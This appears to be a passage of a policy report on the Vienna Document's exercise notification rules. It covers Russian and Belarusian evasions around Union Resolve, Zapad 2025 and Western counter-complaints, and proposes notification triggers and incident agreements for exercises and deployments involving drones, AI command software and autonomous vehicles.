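| 14 to 16 February | Ukraine asked for a meeting with Russia, then for one of all OSCE states | Russia declined both and made accusations against Ukraine |
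| 24 February | | Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus |

Belarus met every deadline. It replied to Lithuania within 48 hours and attended a meeting two days after Lithuania requested one. But the Baltic states still did not learn how many Russian troops were in Belarus or when they would leave.

The reply Belarus did give made little sense. Belarus did not need the exception for snap exercises if Union Resolve was below the thresholds. It had also announced the exercise's name and dates two days ahead, although a snap exercise is meant to surprise the troops. The exercise was missing from the calendar Belarus had sent out for 2022, even though Belarusian commanders had said that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part.

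The State Department concluded that the forces were almost certainly over the limit, and its arithmetic leaves a wide margin for error. It counted 22 battalion groups near Belgorod. At 750 soldiers, 30 armoured vehicles and 18 guns each, they had about 16,500 soldiers, 660 vehicles and 396 guns. To avoid the duty to notify, the groups would on average have had to lack 45 per cent of their soldiers, 24 per cent of their vehicles and 37 per cent of their guns. In southern Belarus the department counted about 19 groups, which at the same strength had over 14,000 soldiers.

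Russia seems to have argued that paragraph 16 applies only to activities above the notification thresholds. The paragraph contains no such condition, and its purpose would be hard to understand if it did, since states can already expect notice of any activity above them.

Zapad 2021, a much larger exercise the previous September, attracted far more attention than Union Resolve. But *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, says that the core of the force that attacked Kyiv reached Belarus only after Zapad had finished. Union Resolve, which Belarus announced with two days' notice, gave that force an official reason to be there.

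### The end of the data exchange

Russia last took part in the yearly exchange of data on armed forces in December 2021, ten weeks before its invasion of Ukraine. According to the State Department, Russia left out of that exchange its forces in the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as well as two types of combat aircraft and one type of attack helicopter.

In January 2024 Russia wrote to the chair of the OSCE's military forum that it would supply no data for that year because, it said, several states had suspended their own obligations towards Russia over the war. This reason has some merit, as Russia's complaints show. But Russia also withheld its data from states that were still sending it theirs, which is hard to explain as retaliation. In 2024 it sent only quarterly summaries of its notifications under the document, and those were empty.

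Other states had stopped sending data earlier, with much less publicity. Uzbekistan last sent its data in 2003. Kyrgyzstan, which is not connected to the network over which states exchange notices, last did so in 2014. Armenia stopped after 2019 and blames its conflict with Azerbaijan. Turkmenistan has improved, and in 2024 it submitted its reports and accepted every inspection. The State Department found no new failings by Belarus that year.

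### Zapad 2025

The next Zapad, from 12 to 16 September 2025, was the first since the invasion. This time the Belarusian government made a particular effort to look open. In May it announced that it would almost halve the number of troops and move the exercise inland, away from the Polish border. *Belarus' Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025), from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, reported that the cut removed any duty to invite observers but that the ministry would invite them anyway. In August the ministry invited all 56 of the other Vienna Document states. The defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, said, "We won't hold our breath for a response," according to TASS's *All signatories to Vienna Document invited to monitor Zapad-2025 exercise* (2025).

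The ministry counted observers from 23 countries. TASS (2025) lists 17 that sent military attachés, and nine of those, including China, Cuba, Iran and Zimbabwe, are outside the OSCE. Three were NATO members: the United States, Turkey and Hungary. TASS also names Germany in place of Hungary, which looks like a mistake. The OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre sent a representative too.

The attendance of two American officers at Zapad-2025 was a surprise. They had "the best places" on the viewing platform, according to Meduza (2025), which cited the New York Times. The Pentagon described their attendance as part of a programme for distinguished visitors, according to Euromaidan Press' *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises in Belarus for first time* (2025). *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025) reports that, days earlier, an American envoy had announced that Belarus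 would release 52 political prisoners in return for relief from some sanctions on its airline. The visit probably had more to do with this thaw in relations than with monitoring the exercise.

Most NATO and EU members did not reply to the invitation. In TASS's *Minsk sees Europe coming to understand need for contacts with Belarus* (2025), Belarusian diplomats complain that attachés from some NATO states pulled out at the last moment, citing instructions, and point out that no state used its right to inspect. Poland closed its border with Belarus.

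Belarus had a point, because the EU (2025) demanded that Belarus and Russia comply fully with the Vienna Document while most EU governments ignored an invitation to observe Zapad that went further than the document required. Visiting officers could have counted the tanks themselves instead of trusting the host's figures. But they would have seen only the less worrying part of the exercise. Lithuanian intelligence put Zapad at 30,000 troops, with 8,000 in Belarus, including 2,000 Russians. That would put about 22,000 in Russia, enough to require both a notice and observers if they belonged to one exercise in the European zone. OSW noted that Moscow left almost all public information about Zapad to Minsk and released very little about its own training grounds, including those in Kaliningrad. It regarded Belarus's openness as a disinformation campaign that the Kremlin had approved.

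Vladimir Putin, meanwhile, claimed that 100,000 troops had taken part in 2025, while a NATO government put the number at 30,000. In 2017 the higher figure had come from NATO's leaders, who spoke of 100,000 troops when Russia gave 12,700. Russia was not sending notices in 2025, so claiming a high number no longer had any drawback for it.

A year later, the Belarusian army held drills near the Polish and Lithuanian borders, and Minsk called them "purely defensive", according to Euronews' *Belarus holds military drills near Polish and Lithuanian borders* (2026).

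### What Russia complains about

On 24 September 2025 a Russian diplomat set out Moscow's case to the OSCE. Bushuev (2025), in *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, says that Russia carried out its commitments in good faith for decades, until Western states began to abandon theirs. By this account:

- Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly say that they will not invite Russia to the events in the document's chapter on military contacts, such as demonstrations of new weapons.
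- The Czech Republic, Poland and Ukraine regularly mark some of their data as not for all participating states.
- NATO holds about fifty major exercises a year near Russia's borders, with more than 300,000 troops in total.
- Poland told the OSCE that about 8,000 troops would take part in its Iron Defender exercise of September 2025, although a Polish deputy defence minister spoke on television of 30,000.

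The first two complaints are about real departures from the document, but they can't explain Russia's conduct in February 2022, when it was still receiving data. The State Department's reports cite the invasion as the reason for the Western suspensions.

The complaint about Iron Defender is more awkward for the West, because NATO made the same charge against Zapad. Liang also gives more than 30,000 troops for the exercise, so the high figure does not come only from Moscow. The figure of 8,000, which comes from Bushuev, is below the threshold for a notice. There may be an innocent explanation, since the lower figure might cover only land troops in the field under one command and the higher one everybody who took part over several weeks. But Gerasimov defended Kavkaz 2016 in the same way, and NATO governments did not accept his explanation.

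Bushuev also treats separate NATO exercises as one, which Giles warned against doing with Russian exercises. He adds Iron Defender to German and Lithuanian exercises, finds a "single underlying operational concept" and counts 60,000 troops in total. He says this is almost ten times the scale of the Russian-Belarusian manoeuvres, which would mean Zapad 2025 involved some 6,000 to 7,000 troops. His president had claimed that same month that it involved 100,000.

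Norway's Cold Response exercise in March 2026 shows how a state can stay below the threshold for mandatory observers without hiding anything. About 25,000 soldiers took part, but only 11,800 were on Norwegian soil, according to the Norwegian Armed Forces' *International Observers Follow Cold Response 2026* (2026). Observers were therefore optional, as they had been for Zapad 2017, but Norway invited seven, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova and Serbia. It also published both troop numbers, sent Russia a detailed overview in November 2025 and had its diplomats inform Russian officials in Moscow and Vienna. Norway had invited Russia to observe the 2022 exercise, but Russia declined, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia will not observe Cold Response NATO exercise* (2022).

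The dispute has not changed since. On 4 December 2026 the Russian magazine Profile reported a joint statement by Russia and Belarus on the "militarisation" of Europe. The two countries called on the OSCE's NATO and EU members to remove the root causes of the security crisis and give up steps that threaten other countries.

### Loopholes, refusals and an end date

Better drafting could have closed some of the gaps. If the document counted everyone who took part over a fortnight, it would have covered Kavkaz 2016, by Gerasimov's own figures. If it limited each state to two snap exercises a year, Russia could not have held 24 in five years without breaking the rules. Poland's representative for OSCE affairs said in 2017 that proposals on snap exercises were under discussion, but Russia opposed tighter rules, and states can change the document only by consensus. NATO might also have objected,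 since a rule that added up related exercises would have covered NATO's exercises too.

Better-drafted rules would not have helped in February 2022, because the duty to explain was already clear, had a deadline and applied whatever the size of the force. Russia answered falsely and then stayed away from the meetings.

Years of smaller evasions had also made that refusal less informative. Russia had been evasive about Kavkaz 2016 and Zapad 2017, and neither exercise led to a war. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of attack and that nine in ten attackers would evade its questions. If only one in ten states holding a harmless exercise would also evade them, an evasive answer raises the neighbour's estimate to 79 per cent. If a state evades questions about eight in ten of its harmless exercises, the same answer raises the estimate only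 to 33 per cent.

Belarus's conduct was therefore the better warning. In 2017 it had invited foreign officers and briefed its neighbours, but in February 2022 it refused an inspection, left the exercise out of its calendar and invited observers from only two countries.

Belarus's notice of the Union Resolve exercise was false, but it included an end date that others could check, 20 February. On 22 February the Russian battalion groups were still in Belarus.

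## Could notification cover exercises that use AI?

In April and May 2026 about 3,500 American soldiers, most of them from one armoured brigade, trained in Germany in an exercise called Combined Resolve. A Ukrainian drone regiment supported the opposing side. Its reconnaissance drones quickly found the American armoured vehicles, and other drones then made mock attacks on them. US officials said the brigade was in effect wiped out, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026). The Americans did better after they learned to hide and disperse.

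The Vienna Document's notification thresholds count soldiers, tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, but not drones. A force of 3,500 soldiers is far below the 9,000 that require notice. In that exercise, the losing side supplied nearly everything that counts toward the thresholds.

Armies are bringing drones and AI into their exercises at the same time, and together the two change what a neighbour can see. Drones don't necessarily use AI, since a pilot can fly one by hand from take-off to impact.

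### What a neighbour would and would not see

Most visibly, machines now do work that soldiers used to do. Saber Junction, an annual American exercise in Bavaria, ran for nearly four weeks in August and September 2026. The general in charge of the training unit there said it had 1,900 drones, and the Army's chief technology officer said about half of the main brigade's clashes with the opposing side began with a drone, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). Satellites can photograph parked tanks, but they can't see small drones stored in boxes, which is where the drones spend most of an exercise.

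Other changes barely alter how an exercise looks. In July 2026 nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand spent ten days in the Californian desert for Project Convergence-Capstone 6 (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*). They tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit, including command systems that use AI. One drone searched for possible targets, and troops then directed it towards one while an autonomous Canadian Cessna provided surveillance from above. Driverless 20-tonne lorries carried supplies. Batteries performed poorly in heat of up to 50.5°C, and one drone malfunctioned in an early test.

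California lies outside the Vienna Document's zone. If the same force had exercised in Germany under a single command, its size would probably have required a notice listing the number of troops, tanks and guns. The notice would not have covered the command software or the driverless lorries, which look like ordinary lorries in satellite photographs.

Headquarters work is even harder to see, because from outside it looks like people at computers. The French army has built a command system called Arcadia with French companies and has tried it in exercises in Romania and France. It planned to use Arcadia again at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Arcadia is France's alternative to Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data and helps commanders find targets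 and decide faster. NATO staff began training on Maven in August 2025. In November 2026, NATO operators also built and used AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

Faster planning may matter most to a worried neighbour. An offensive is detectable partly because preparing it takes weeks. If software cuts the staff work from weeks to days, units can move sooner after a government decides to attack, and the neighbour has less time to notice. Faster planning also makes notices less accurate. A Vienna Document notice is sent 42 days ahead and gives the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, which suits a scripted exercise. But in California the opposing force could act freely, and commanders who replan every few hours cannot say six weeks ahead what their troops will be doing on the ninth day.

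### Miotto's proposal

Miotto has made the most detailed attempt to apply the Vienna Document to military AI, but does not propose notification or observation of exercises. Miotto does not expect the OSCE states to amend the document soon, because of the war in Ukraine, so the measures Miotto does propose would be voluntary, and states outside Europe could copy them.

| Chapter of the Vienna Document | What states do under it now | What Miotto would add |
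| --- | --- | --- |
| II, defence planning | Exchange their plans for forces, training, major purchases, doctrine and budgets, and answer questions about them | AI spending, research, weapons that include AI, and new doctrines for using them |
| III, risk reduction | Report and explain hazardous military incidents through contact points | Incidents that involve AI, and a shared record of where each happened, what system was involved and what went wrong |
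| IV, contacts | Demonstrate new types of major weapon | Demonstrations of weapons with AI, such as an armoured vehicle that plans its own route |
| V, notification of exercises | Announce exercises above the thresholds | Nothing |
| VI, observation of exercises | Invite observers to the larger ones | Nothing, because states would find it too sensitive and intrusive |

Miotto chose these measures by asking what states might accept. Armies are unlikely to reveal the weaknesses of their AI systems to rivals, and experts are unsure how to test such systems reliably. Miotto therefore focuses on the vehicle rather than the software it carries. A state could show foreign officers how an armoured vehicle gets around an obstacle without handing over the algorithm or its training data. It might even want to, because the demonstration would show its strength.

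The measure on incidents is the most useful of the three. If a drone strays across a border, the neighbour needs a quick explanation, and the two states don't have to agree first on whether the navigation software counts as AI. The same was true when an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022.

A neighbour would learn less from demonstrations. The exemption for states that buy an already demonstrated type makes sense for a tank, which is much the same in any army, but two armies could buy the same drone and run different software on it. Demonstrations would also go out of date quickly, since senior officers in California said that technology and tactics were changing almost daily, and the Vienna Document allows a state a year to show a new weapon.

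Defence planning data are useful for judging a rival over several years, but they would not help an officer who sees two hundred drones take off near the border and wants to know whether this is an exercise or the start of a war.

Miotto's article is also limited to AI that improves the weapons listed in the Vienna Document, which excludes warships, nuclear command systems, and software like Maven when staff use it to plan in a headquarters. The list has no category for drones either, although Miotto's main example is a reconnaissance drone on a border.

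Exercise notices arguably belonged on the list. Miotto draws on research about cyber weapons suggesting that rivals will exchange doctrines but not let each other watch cyber exercises, while friendly states may accept both notices and observers. If so, the states that need notices least would be the ones that adopted them. But a notice is much less intrusive than a visit. Stating that drones will fly in a certain area on certain dates discloses little about how they work. It would also tell neighbours why a drone is at the border, which is the question Miotto expects them to ask.

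### What UNIDIR asked states

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) started from the dangers of AI rather than from existing rules. Its project began with a plan of work, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), which suggested that states might write measures for particular capabilities or operations. The following year, Puscas catalogued the risks in *AI and International Security*, separating risks of the technology itself, such as malfunctions, hacking and operators who trust a system too much, from risks to global security, such as miscalculation and escalation. Puscas deliberately left measures out of the catalogue.

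The measures came in 2024, in a report with the same main title as the plan of work. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, listed ten and put them to diplomats from every regional group of the UN at a workshop in May. They scored each option from 1 to 4, once for how acceptable it was politically and once for how much good it would do. These are some of the average scores:

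| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles or limits for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

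Exercise notification is not among the ten, which is a little surprising because the same report reviews the Helsinki and Vienna rules and notes that in 2017 a UN commission recommended advance notice of major manoeuvres. Puscas thinks existing measures may have limited or no use as templates for AI, because AI is complex and has so many uses. Miotto is more optimistic about the old rules, largely because of the shift of attention from software to vehicles.

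The diplomats did not score exercise notices, but a duty to notify most resembles an option they did score, agreements on specific high-risk uses. They rated that option highest for impact and lower for acceptability. Puscas suggests that it seemed less acceptable because it implied a political commitment. But the report describes the scores as illustrative, and a gap of a few tenths between averages from one workshop is weak evidence.

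A notice covering AI is difficult to design because, as some workshop participants said, AI has no clear definition and is not a single technology or capability. Others answered that states had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That is a good answer for talks, strategies and codes of conduct, where people can use a word loosely and still learn something. But it is a poor answer for notices, because the officer deciding whether to send one has to know whether the exercise is covered.

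### Why "uses AI" would not work as a trigger

A rule that states must announce any exercise that uses AI would soon cover every exercise. The Pentagon's Maven system has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton 2026). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). An army that relies on such software for its daily business cannot exercise without it. The rule would also cover an exercise by a company of 120 soldiers if its sergeant used AI software to translate a manual.

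A rule that catches everything may sound safe, but it would weaken the warning that a missing notice gives. In the earlier invented example, where nine in ten genuine exercisers and three in ten attackers sent a notice, silence raised a neighbour's suspicion from 10 to 44 per cent. Now suppose the rule covers so many small exercises that officers forget half the notices, while attackers behave as before. Silence raises the suspicion only to

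(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 13 per cent.

With a broad trigger, a neighbouring state receives far more notifications but loses almost all of the warning that a missing one would give. The trigger has to be narrow enough for states to comply nearly every time.

### Three candidate triggers

**The number of uncrewed vehicles.** States could add a fifth threshold to the existing four, so that an exercise with, say, 500 drones would need a notice whatever its number of troops. The method would be familiar, since officers already count tanks, but drones are harder to count. If a small drone travels in a box measuring 40 by 40 by 15 centimetres, 1,200 of them take up about 29 cubic metres and fit into one ordinary 20-foot shipping container.

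The rule would also have to specify how to count drones. The 1,900 drones in Bavaria are the training unit's total inventory, not the number it flew on any one day. If states counted drones as they count troops, by the number involved at the same time, an army that flew 100 different drones a day for twelve days would use 1,200 drones, but its count would never exceed 100.

A fixed number would also quickly become outdated. Armies are buying more drones, so the rule would cover more and more exercises, until it had the same defect as a rule based on "uses AI".

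Notification could depend on what the software does. States would announce exercises in which it performs a function that worries others, such as selecting targets without a person approving each one. This rule comes closest to the actual concern and would not go out of date as drones multiply. But compliance would be almost impossible to observe, because a drone diving on a target looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. An army could also have an operator approve every target during the exercise, then change the setting in war. The notice would reveal to a rival how far the army trusts its machines, and a government that sent one might face criticism from states that want a ban on autonomous weapons. Honest states would therefore be at a disadvantage.

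States could base notification on location, announcing exercises in which uncrewed vehicles operate close to another state's territory. The neighbour could detect many breaches on its own, which is what makes the American-Russian notices of missile launches work. Announcing these exercises would also reveal little that the neighbour couldn't see anyway. An army could avoid giving notice by exercising further from the border, but that is mostly what the neighbour wants. Before Zapad 2025, Belarus moved the exercise inland to look harmless.

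A zone of 50 kilometres is about the widest in which a neighbour with ordinary ground radar could hope to notice a breach. Ground radar signals travel roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the earth hides low aircraft. The greatest distance at which the radar can detect a drone, in kilometres, is about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*d*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *d* the height of the drone, both in metres. For an antenna at 10 metres and a drone at 100 metres, that gives 4.1 × (3.2 + 10), or about 54 kilometres. Small drones reflect little, so the real distance is often shorter. Radar aircraft could detect a drone from further away.

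A location-based trigger has other weaknesses. It misses long-range drones that take off from deep inside a country. It also covers territory unevenly, since a 50-kilometre zone would take in most of Kaliningrad but only a sliver of Russia as a whole.

| Trigger | Can a neighbour see it? | How easy is it to evade? | What does a notice give away? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 500 uncrewed vehicles | Large ones yes, small ones rarely | Easy, by splitting or rotating the force | Roughly how many drones a unit has |
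| Software selects targets without approval | No | Very easy | How much the army delegates to machines |
| Uncrewed vehicles within 50 km of a border | Often, by radar | Hard without moving away, except for long-range drones | Little the neighbour could not see |

The best rule would probably combine location with a modest number of aircraft, for example by requiring notice when more than 200 uncrewed aircraft fly on any one day within 50 kilometres of another state. This threshold would exempt small flights, such as a border guard flying two drones along a fence. The function AI performs should not determine whether notice is required, but the notice could still include a field for it.

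This rule would miss headquarters exercises, because a division's staff can rehearse an attack with Maven or Arcadia without flying any drones. States could instead require notice whenever a headquarters above a certain level holds an exercise, which is close to what Germany proposed in 1991. Such a rule would not need to mention AI. It would also cover a staff working with paper maps, and it would have covered Able Archer. The objections that defeated Germany's proposal would presumably still apply.

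### A sample notice

The exercise and the new fields below are invented. A state plans to have one brigade defend a river line with 3,000 troops and 1,200 drones. No troops will land from the sea, from helicopters or by parachute.

Under today's rules, the state would not have to list the exercise in its calendar or invite observers, because the force is a single brigade and falls below all four thresholds. It would have to send a notice only if it held no larger exercise that year and chose this one as the exercise it must announce. Neighbours could still request an inspection or an explanation.

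Under the combined rule, the state would send this by 24 July, 42 days before the start:

| Field | Sample entry (illustration only) | On today's form? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and purpose | Amber Heron 2028, defence of a river line | Yes |
| Command | One brigade headquarters | Yes |
| Dates | 4 to 15 September 2028, with the field phase from 7 to 13 September | Yes |
| Troops and equipment | 3,000 troops, 40 tanks, 180 armoured vehicles, 24 guns, 6 helicopters | Yes |
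| Area | Coordinates, with the nearest edge 30 km from the border | Yes |
| Uncrewed vehicles | At most 1,200 aircraft, 100 of them heavier than 25 kg, and 30 ground vehicles | New |
| Busiest day | At most 350 uncrewed aircraft flying | New |
| Distance limit | No uncrewed aircraft within 15 km of the border | New |
| Loss of contact | Aircraft land or turn back within five minutes | New |
| Jamming | 8 to 12 September, inside the area | New |
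| Choice of targets | Software proposes targets, and an operator approves each mock attack | New, voluntary |
| Duty officer | Telephone number, day and night | New |

The distance limit and the entry on lost contact would help a neighbour most. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 12.5 kilometres in five minutes, so even if it loses contact at the edge of the area and heads straight for the border, it should come down or turn back about 17 kilometres short of it. A neighbour that detects a drone 10 kilometres from the border therefore knows that something has gone wrong beyond an ordinary loss of contact, and has a number to call. India and Pakistan use distance in the same way for their missile tests.

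The jamming entry matters because jamming is now a normal part of such exercises and can cause the kind of failures that alarm people. A neighbour whose patrol drones malfunctioned on 9 September would have an innocent explanation to check first.

The new numbers are ceilings because a brigade breaks and replaces drones every day, so an exact figure sent six weeks ahead would almost always be wrong. A ceiling such as "at most 1,200" stays true unless the state brings more. Puscas notes that states sometimes send wrong data under the Biological Weapons Convention merely because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate, and that such errors can erode trust.

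Some armies already disclose more than this to journalists. The American general in Bavaria volunteered the figure of 1,900 drones, and the French army has named the exercises in which it tried Arcadia. But those armies were talking to their own public about equipment they were proud of, and they may be less willing to put such details on a form that goes to Moscow. The entries on lost contact and jamming would be the most sensitive, because an enemy could use them to work out how to bring the drones down. A state could round the five minutes up to ten, provided that it also moved the area back.

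If the new rule kept the exemption for snap exercises, a state could avoid giving notice by calling its exercise a snap exercise. Three thousand soldiers with drones in lorries can move overnight, so a surprise drill is easy to hold and easy to mistake for an attack. States might agree to drop the exemption in return for a shorter notice period for small drone forces, perhaps a week. A week would also be more realistic for officers who do not know six weeks ahead which drones they will have.

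The entry on the choice of targets is the most closely related to AI, but it would reassure a neighbouring state least. Nobody outside the brigade could easily confirm it, which is a problem for any notice about software. The entry could also be true but misleading. For example, if the software proposes 350 targets in an hour and one operator approves them all, the operator has about ten seconds for each.

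## Could tests and deployments of autonomous systems be announced and observed?

An army exercise has a commander who can call it off, and a worried neighbour can ask that commander's government what the troops are doing. An autonomous boat on trial in the open sea may be out of contact with its owners for hours. If it turns towards a foreign destroyer and holds that course, an officer may have ordered it to approach, its programmers may have told it to investigate large ships without considering warships, or its steering may have failed. The destroyer's captain would want to react differently in each case, but the boat would look the same from the bridge.

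In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace the problem to a difference in how people and machines follow orders. A human officer can act sensibly on a vague instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous vehicle follows its program even in situations nobody foresaw when writing it, so it can work as designed and still do something no commander wanted.

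Militaries also expect to lose contact with these vehicles and design for it. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the United States needs weapons that can finish a mission without human control where communications are impossible. A government that agreed to a ceasefire while such a weapon was on its way could not call it back. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which the British and Americans fought after their diplomats had made peace because the news had not yet reached them. They also point out that governments have never fully controlled their human forces either.

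A state sometimes deploys a boat because nobody can prove what it is doing, and it will not want to announce that deployment. In *Caught in the Undertow* (2025), Laurel Baker of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory points out that many uncrewed vessels have both civilian and military uses and can swap their equipment. A boat that maps the seabed for scientists could also be mapping it for a navy. Baker expects states to use such vessels for hostile acts short of war, and hypothesizes that gaps in maritime law will make the results harder to predict.

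### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) describes how they harassed it for nearly half an hour, dumping fuel over its wings and sensors, until one clipped its propeller. Its operators had to crash it into the sea. Russia later gave both pilots medals, so it almost certainly approved of what they had done.

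*Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, argues that the pilots' conduct would have broken the American-Russian Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. His *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) concedes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the incident. The two claims are compatible, because a rule covering drones would have given Washington a clear breach to complain about but would not have stopped pilots who meant to interfere.

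Human operators were steering the Reaper throughout, so the Americans knew what it had done. If an autonomous drone were out of contact, its owner might know only that it had disappeared. Kahn therefore argues that states need to agree on a mechanism for handling accidents with autonomous systems before a serious one happens.

The best-documented incidents, including Russian harassment of other Reapers over Syria, involve people interfering with remotely piloted drones. The fear that a rival will misread software is still mostly a prediction. Shugart acknowledges in his CNAS study that few major wars have begun by accident. The study's best historical example is the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which bad weather and false radar returns convinced American sailors that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking. The attack apparently never happened, but the United States used it to justify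 entering the war directly.

The study gives reasons to expect more danger between the United States and China. An incident would probably happen in waters or airspace that China claims and the United States regards as international, so each side would blame the other for being there. Missiles also give a large advantage to the fleet that fires first. If striking first meant losing 20 units instead of the 40 assumed earlier, a 20 per cent suspicion of attack would be enough to make it look better than waiting, and a strange manoeuvre by one drone might create much of that suspicion.

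### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre's main answer is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mostly for aircraft and ships. It would have several parts:

- rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles that meet another state's forces;
- notices about possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas;
- consultation between the two militaries to settle questions;
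- possibly a hotline for incidents as they happen.

The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but the states would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the other is prize law, the rules European states developed from the twelfth century onwards for ships in wartime. A captain months from home could not ask for instructions, so the rules set out which ships could be attacked, how ships should identify themselves and how captors had to treat crews. An autonomous vehicle is in a similar position, but it lacks a captain's judgement when the rules don't fit.

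The strongest argument for rules of conduct is that a rival can see whether a vehicle obeys them. Outsiders cannot inspect its software, but a radar operator can tell whether it kept its distance. Ideally, breaking a rule would also hurt the side that broke it. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the ban on refusing to take prisoners. An army that breaks this ban will face enemies who fight to the end because they expect no mercy.

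Horowitz and Scharre mainly worry that new technology can put states that follow a rule at too great a military disadvantage. Prize law required warships to deal with merchant ships in ways that forced a submarine to surface, where it was easy to sink. In the First World War states abandoned the rules and sank merchant ships without warning. An autonomous boat might likewise be much more useful if it could approach warships closely, which would tempt its owner to ignore a rule about keeping its distance. Horowitz and Scharre also note that incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued despite maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014. They find some encouragement in a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, who proposed confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

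The proposal does not define which deployments would need a notice. Many patrols in disputed areas are meant to watch the other side, and announcing them would give it time to hide things. States would probably announce only the patrols they wanted a rival to see, so the rival could conclude very little from a missing notice.

The hotline would be more useful. It doesn't require the states to agree in advance on which vehicles count, and neither side has to use it until something has gone wrong. *Trust by Design?* also recommends that the United States and China agree on how to notify each other of incidents. A hotline still depends on someone answering, though. Horowitz and Scharre admit that military talks are hardest to hold when they are most needed. China has cut off military contacts during disputes with Washington.

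### Declaring how a machine will respond

States that cannot agree on common rules could each announce their own. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a statement such as "If you fire at our autonomous ship/aircraft/vehicle, it will fire back defensively", along with a promise that the system will never fire first. They call this a "shoot-second" posture, and if every state adopted it, no autonomous system would start a fight.

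That is true only if the machines never mistake something else for an attack. Suppose armed autonomous vehicles from two navies meet 5,000 times a year, and each vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance per meeting of wrongly concluding that the other has fired. With 10,000 chances for a mistake, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a very reliable machine might not be reliable enough. The declaration would also make the mistake worse, because the vehicle that really was fired on would be programmed to shoot back.

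States would also have to decide what counts as being fired at. The Russian pilots over the Black Sea dumped fuel on the Reaper and collided with it without firing a shot. A drone programmed to treat the collision as an attack might have killed a pilot. But if collisions did not count as attacks, a rival could ram and destroy the drones without triggering the declared response.

Horowitz and Scharre themselves object that some declarations are not believable. They doubt, for example, that anyone would believe a government that said its machines would automatically start a war and that no leader could stop them. The 2024 study goes further and lists the response rules inside uncrewed vehicles among the things that states cannot readily verify. A rival could test a declaration by provoking the vehicle, and the study warns that militaries may do this to learn how it is programmed. A declared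 response might therefore lead to the kind of encounter it is supposed to prevent.

### Markings and closed areas

A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. Software has no such visible sign, so Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to indicate how autonomous a vehicle is. Alternatively, states could reserve certain types of vehicle for certain behaviour, as they reserve some aircraft for conventional weapons.

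A marking helps only if owners have good reason to use it truthfully. A navy might mark its remotely controlled boats as autonomous to make rivals keep away. Horowitz and Scharre also point out that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define, and that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, which can lead to fatal accidents. A foreign officer watching from a distance would be even more likely to misunderstand such a system. Trusting a marking but misunderstanding it could be more dangerous than having no marking.

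The label could also become false during a mission. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that many remotely piloted vehicles may in future switch to autonomous operation when they lose communications. The 2024 study accordingly holds that a rival can verify a vehicle's markings and lights, but not whether it is under remote control. It also proposes a signal that an uncrewed vehicle has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer has effective control of it. That signal would be more useful to the destroyer's captain than a label giving the vehicle's level of autonomy.

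An attacker could abuse the signal by steering a boat into foreign waters and announcing that it had malfunctioned. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. If nine in ten owners of faulty boats send the signal and nine in ten deliberate intruders send it too, the neighbour's suspicion stays at 20 per cent after receiving it. Now suppose that sending the signal gives the neighbour the right to tow the boat away and examine it. Few navies would deliberately hand over a working boat. If only one in ten deliberate intruders now sends the signal, the neighbour's suspicion after receiving it falls to about 3 per cent.

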